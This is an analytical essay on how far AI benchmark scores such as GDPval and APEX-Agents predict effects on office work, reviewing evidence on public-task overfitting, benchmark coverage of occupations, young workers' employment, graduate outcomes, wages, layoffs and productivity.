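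Mercor has written 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and every leading model does worse on them than on the public GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on the extended version, a drop of 12.5 points that is too large to be due to chance. The second score appears to cover only the new tasks. If it were an average over old and new tasks, Opus 5.5 would have scored only about 56% on the new ones.

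The new tasks may be harder than the originals, since Mercor did not necessarily match their difficulty. Its extension of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic questions, clearly differs from the original. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.0% on the original and 61.0% on the extended version. Training on the public questions would not explain that increase, so a change in score between versions can have other causes.

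The other possibility is that developers trained their models on the public tasks or on close imitations. If so, some models' scores would probably fall much further than others'. On GDPval, the drops range from 9.5 points for Gemini 4 Argon to 17.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. That range is consistent with this explanation, but with only 132 new tasks, chance could produce much of the difference.

Stronger evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs that Mercor has extended in the same way. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.9% on the public tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 77.8%, but both scored 78.7% on the extended version. Harder tasks should have lowered both scores, yet GPT-5.6 Terra's rose slightly. The extension has only 50 new tasks, so the tie may be partly luck, but fitting to the public tasks is the most natural explanation. If this happens in software tests, it may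 well happen in tests of office work too.

Public tasks can also become easier as they age. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

Whatever the cause, a company's own assignments will be new to the model, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the model will do on them. Even that figure is higher than the best GDPval score in February.

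### How much of the economy the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched the questions in each test to tasks on the list, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matches. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met this standard. They belong to 208 occupations, so the other 715 had no covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that these tests hardly cover.

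The 90% says less about office work than it seems to, because the list includes roofers, nurses and everyone else. Coverage is much better in the occupations that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI and office jobs:

| Group of occupations | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
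| Office and administrative support | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |

Even these figures overstate coverage, because an occupation counts as covered if a test includes just one of its tasks. The list gives 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts, advising clients, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants. Lawyers would count as covered by a test that included only the drafting.

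Mercor left out tests that the best models had nearly mastered and limited the number from any one field, so it probably undercounts the work that AI does best. It calls the results provisional for this reason. Mercor also supplies several of the 29 tests and would profit from filling the gaps.

Mercor found that test makers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. Their tests cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, even though those jobs are just as exposed to AI.

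## Whether doing the tasks means replacing the workers

Even a test that covered every task lawyers do would not show how many lawyers firms will employ, because employers decide that. By late 2026, total US employment was still growing and layoffs were rare. But in one large set of payroll records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

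### Why a job can outlast many of its tasks

A job consists of many tasks, and when a technology takes over some of them, the effect on workers depends on which ones. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT compared two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cites CNBC. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32%, but their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175%, while their wages fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson argue that when a technology removes the easy tasks, fewer but more skilled workers remain, and they earn more. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, and pay falls. A benchmark of clerical tasks in the 1980s might have shown that computers were good at both jobs, but nobody could have predicted these changes in employment from the scores.

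Checking also takes up some of the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes a professional two hours, checking an agent's answer takes half an hour, and the professional has to redo every wrong answer from scratch. With an agent that is right 24% of the time, the professional would spend an average of 2.02 hours per task, slightly more than without the agent. With one that is right 84% of the time, the average would be 49 minutes. If checking took an hour and a half, as it might for a legal memo with many sources, even the better agent would cut the two hours by only about 10%.

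Companies also take years to reorganise, as Nadella argued when he separated knowledge work from the knowledge worker. Jobs do seem to be changing from within. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined US survey data with measures of AI exposure and adoption. They found that since language models appeared, workers with high exposure and adoption have changed what they do within their jobs noticeably more than other workers. These workers have also become less likely to switch jobs, or to find one when unemployed, so people already in these jobs may be adapting while those outside find it harder to get in.

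Finally, cheaper work can increase demand. If a contract review costs half as much, companies may have lawyers review contracts that they used to sign unread. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. According to Fortune's Chinese edition, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, began promoting this argument in April 2026 and wrote in May that there was no evidence of AI causing unemployment.

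These are good reasons not to read a score of 84% as a forecast that 84% of analysts will lose their jobs. They offer less reassurance to graduates, because a firm can hire fewer juniors if AI helps its experienced staff get through more work, even if the AI can't do a whole job.

### A hypothetical team of ten

If AI took over half the tasks of a team of ten analysts, and the tasks all took about the same time, it would free the time of five people. If checking the AI's work took up one person's time, the same output would require six people. Whether the firm kept only six would depend on how much more work its clients wanted.

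| Growth in demand for the team's work | People needed if checking takes a fifth of the time saved | People needed if checking takes half of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.5 |
| One-third | 8 | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 12.5 |
| Doubles | 12 | 15 |

To keep all ten analysts busy with light checking, demand has to grow by two-thirds. This could happen if the firm passed the whole saving on to clients. If wages were its only cost, its price would fall by 40%, and clients who kept spending the same amount would buy two-thirds more work. But if the firm kept half the saving as profit, the price would fall by only 20%, and the same spending would buy a quarter more work, enough for 7.5 analysts. So jobs are safest where competition forces prices down and clients want much more work than they can afford now.

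If demand doesn't grow and two analysts leave each year for other jobs, the firm can shrink from ten analysts to six in two years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The four graduates it would otherwise have hired lose out. After that, a team of six with the same turnover rate would hire 1.2 people a year instead of two. None of this would appear in layoff statistics, and no existing analyst would have lost a job to AI.

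### Young workers in exposed occupations

Something like this may be happening in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

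They found no widespread job losses. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. The gap was much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, their employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 19%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

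About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. If some firms hired young people for those jobs instead, part of the gap is a shift from one kind of work to another. Any such shift was too small to offset the decline, and total employment of this age group at the firms still fell by 1.9%. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is still far from coming true, since a fall of 11% took three and a half years.

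As in the hypothetical team, the change came through hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller than the one among young workers with the least exposure. Hiring rates also fell, and after 2022 a gap opened between the rates for more and less exposed young workers.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between occupations) more common. The link weakened with age and almost disappeared for workers over 40. Among older workers, employment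 was slightly higher where use was more collaborative.

One possible reason is that language models are good at what can be learned from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced people also know things they picked up on the job, such as which client will object to which clause. If so, AI makes senior lawyers more productive and reduces the need for junior ones. Law firms would eventually run short of senior lawyers, because they all start as juniors. But a single firm can hope to hire its seniors from competitors, so it has little reason to train people for the good of the profession.

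### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They ruled out some other explanations fairly convincingly. The gap remains when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms, so the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring can't explain all of it. It also remains when they account for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022.

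Education is harder to rule out. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers reasonably treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range.

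Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, boomed during the pandemic and has since fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took it below its level in 2018 and 2019, and it was still falling in 2026, long after a return to normal should have ended.

The weakest point is that ADP's clients may not be typical. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data, and the true figure for the survey could have been zero. The ADP sample contains mostly larger firms and has more workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. There may well be a national gap, but 19% is probably too high an estimate.

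Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* describes similar disagreements between other studies. Researchers using the government's monthly household survey found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations than for others. That survey is too small to measure narrow age groups reliably, so it could easily miss a problem that affects only people in their early twenties. Other researchers found that advertisements for exposed jobs began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

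The APEX-Agents scores make the timing even harder to explain. By July 2025 the gap for young workers was already 15%. Grok 4, which came out that month, later passed about 15% of the tasks. By June 2026 the best agents were passing about 45%, yet the gap had widened by only four points. Most of the gap therefore opened while agents were failing nearly all such assignments. Either AI was not the main cause, or employers cut junior hiring because of tools much simpler than autonomous agents, such as chatbots that help senior staff write first drafts. If employers were responding to chatbots, most of the effect of late-2026 agents is still to come. Employment also reacts slowly to changes in hiring, so a sharp cut in hiring in the spring of 2026 would barely have shown up by June.

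### The graduates of 2026

If AI is replacing office workers, new graduates should be among the first to suffer, because they depend on hiring more than anyone else. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates college majors by their exposure to AI. It combines data on which occupations recent graduates of each major entered before generative AI spread with ratings of the tasks in those occupations. Because the majors' ratings use these older job patterns, they don't depend on how graduates later reacted to AI.

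The version of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) that the US Census Bureau published in September reports initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings for the most exposed new graduates. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) names retail and food service as the main destinations.

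*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares this with graduating into a major recession, especially for computer science graduates. The comparison is fair for earnings, since a large recession typically reduces the average graduate's first-year earnings by about 10%. But the headline overstates how certain the cause is. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks the findings strengthen the case that AI played a part, but that the fall in technology hiring after the pandemic is still part of the explanation. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Smith (2026) similarly concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

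Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when graduates enter the job market and their unemployment is normally almost two points higher than in the rest of the year. They expected this to be the first summer in which companies used AI widely enough for its effects to show. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking, which added almost two points to the rate.

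Both findings can be true. A history graduate and a computer science graduate count equally in Fairlie and Wu's average, so trouble in a few majors may barely change it. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is employed, so does not appear in unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if employers had been gradually reducing junior hiring since 2022, the comparison years would already include some of the decline.

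The share of graduates working in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly over three years, according to *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers. The share was higher in 2017, well before ChatGPT, and EPI concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be behind the weak market for graduates. As with unemployment, a national average could hide a serious problem in some majors.

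Layoffs show even less sign that AI is replacing workers. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from workers in exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise and stay high among college-educated workers in those occupations, and in the San Francisco Bay Area. By September, the three-month average of claims from exposed occupations had fallen by 4.4% or 9.1%, depending on the measure of exposure. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that layoffs were also very low nationally that month, with fewer than 200,000 new claims a week.

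These figures are good news for people who already have jobs, but they don't show what is happening to new graduates, most of whom haven't worked long enough to claim benefits. They also miss firms that shrink by leaving posts empty, because that doesn't lead to any claims.

In October the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide and reduce entry-level openings for graduates, according to Puri (2026), in *Graduates Face AI Job Crisis as IMF Warns Technology Could Wipe Out*. The 40% includes jobs in which AI might make workers more productive rather than replace them. A more specific concern was that investment in AI in Asia was raising growth and profits without necessarily creating jobs for young graduates.

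### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers could also benefit from AI by holding down pay. Slok changed his mind about AI's effects on workers in July, after he and his colleague Edlich compared wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 (*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, 2026). They measured each occupation's exposure to AI using records of what people do with Claude. They estimate that after 2023, growth in inflation-adjusted wages was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations than it would otherwise have been. They found no detectable effect on employment, and concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI through smaller pay rises instead of job cuts.

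Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so something unrelated to AI in two or three of them could change the result. Ben Zipperer, an economist at EPI, finds the sample too small to be convincing. He also points out that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings on other workers and raise their pay, which would make programmers' pay look worse by comparison. ifeng reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on pay in any industry or group, but does see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs.

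The study is even less informative about bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The estimated pay loss was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while the highest earners showed no significant effect. It would be strange if a technology that is best at professional desk work mainly hurt service workers' pay, so there is reason to suspect another cause, such as the end of the unusually fast pay rises that low-paid workers received after the pandemic.

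Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the opposite, with a clear gap in young people's employment and little difference in base pay. The employment results don't necessarily conflict, because a fall among workers in their early twenties would barely show in totals for all ages. The ADP pay records leave out bonuses, which make up much of a banker's income, so a bank could cut its analysts' bonuses without changing these figures.

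### What employers say about their cuts

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, and attributed the decision to AI. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* mentions the panic that followed, but argues that the predicted mass unemployment has not happened and that any net effect of AI on employment is probably positive. The institute has close ties to the Trump administration, which favours rapid development of AI, though its point about total employment agrees with the payroll data.

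Dorsey's stated reason for the cuts may be his real one, but it doesn't show that AI could do the work of 4,000 people. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are disappointing, has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than about mistakes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accuses companies in general of doing this. According to Fairlie and Wu, he said that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting.

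The APEX-Agents scores partly support Andreessen. The month Dorsey made his announcement, the best agent passed about a third of the tasks, so a bank's claim to have replaced half its analysts with agents would not have been credible. But Block employs many programmers, and agents were much better at programming than at office work. Andreessen also set the bar too high by asking whether AI could do whole jobs. As a major investor in AI companies, he benefits if the public believes that AI doesn't destroy jobs.

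Showing that AI caused a job cut requires knowing what the same company would have done without it. Researchers have tried comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but adopters differ in other ways. A growing firm may buy AI tools because it has money to spend, and would have hired more people anyway, while a struggling one may buy them because it was already planning layoffs. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects better AI, in which case AI would reduce employment there before doing any of the work.

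### Banks, consultancies and law firms

The national figures don't necessarily apply to the three professions in APEX-Agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that people can do from home but that have relatively low exposure to AI, because so much of the work involves dealing with people. The large gap for young workers therefore comes mainly from other occupations. They also group workers by occupation, which puts an associate who spends most of the day on research in the same group as a lawyer who spends it in court. AI could threaten the associate's job long before it affected the average lawyer.

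All three professions traditionally employ many juniors under a few senior people who bring in clients. Such a firm can quickly cut its hiring of juniors, since many leave within a few years anyway. How much it would want to cut depends on how clients pay and how much more work they would buy.

In investment banking, the fee for advising on a merger usually depends on the size of the deal and not on the analysts' hours, so a bank can save analysts' time without earning less. Cheaper analysis is also unlikely to create many more mergers, because companies' reasons for merging have little to do with what the analysis costs. Banks will therefore probably need fewer analysts, unless they use the time to pitch for business they would otherwise have ignored.

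Many law firms bill by the hour. If an agent does ten hours of research in one, the firm loses nine hours of income unless it raises its rates or charges a fixed fee, so it has a reason to adopt AI slowly. Its clients have the opposite interest and may demand lower bills or keep more of the work in their own legal departments. People would probably also buy more legal work if it were cheaper. However, checking the agents' work is expensive, and even the best agents failed on most of the finished documents in Harvey's test.

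Consulting falls in between. Clients often pay a fixed price for a team and a project, so the consultancy at first keeps any savings from using agents. But a client with access to the same agents may do the analysis itself and pay only for advice. Demand for the consultancy's junior staff could then fall even if the firm never adopted AI.

Autor and Thompson's comparison of clerks suggests how pay might change. If agents take over the routine part of an analyst's work, the analysts who remain should be fewer and better paid, like the accounting clerks. If agents take over the difficult part, lower-paid people could do the job, as happened with the inventory clerks. Lawyers have some protection against this because much of their work legally requires a licence, while bankers and consultants have less.

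### Why productivity hardly settles the question

If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, companies should be producing much more per hour of work. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

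This makes it unlikely that AI has already taken over a large share of office work. But it does not show that the technology is weak, because a powerful tool with few users can affect the total as much as a weak tool with many. The hypothetical team of ten produced the same amount with 40% less labour. If such teams accounted for 1% of the country's working hours, the total saving would be 0.4% of hours. An AI that saved 2% of people's time across a fifth of all working hours would also save 0.4%. Either saving would be hard to detect in a figure that changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

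If capable agents are spreading slowly, output per worker should rise sharply at the firms that use AI most and little elsewhere, whereas weak agents should produce only small gains even at those firms. This is difficult to measure in professional services, where a bank's output, for example, is usually measured by its fee income. If competition forced banks to pass all the savings on to clients, measured output per hour might not rise at all unless statisticians recorded that the same advice had become cheaper.
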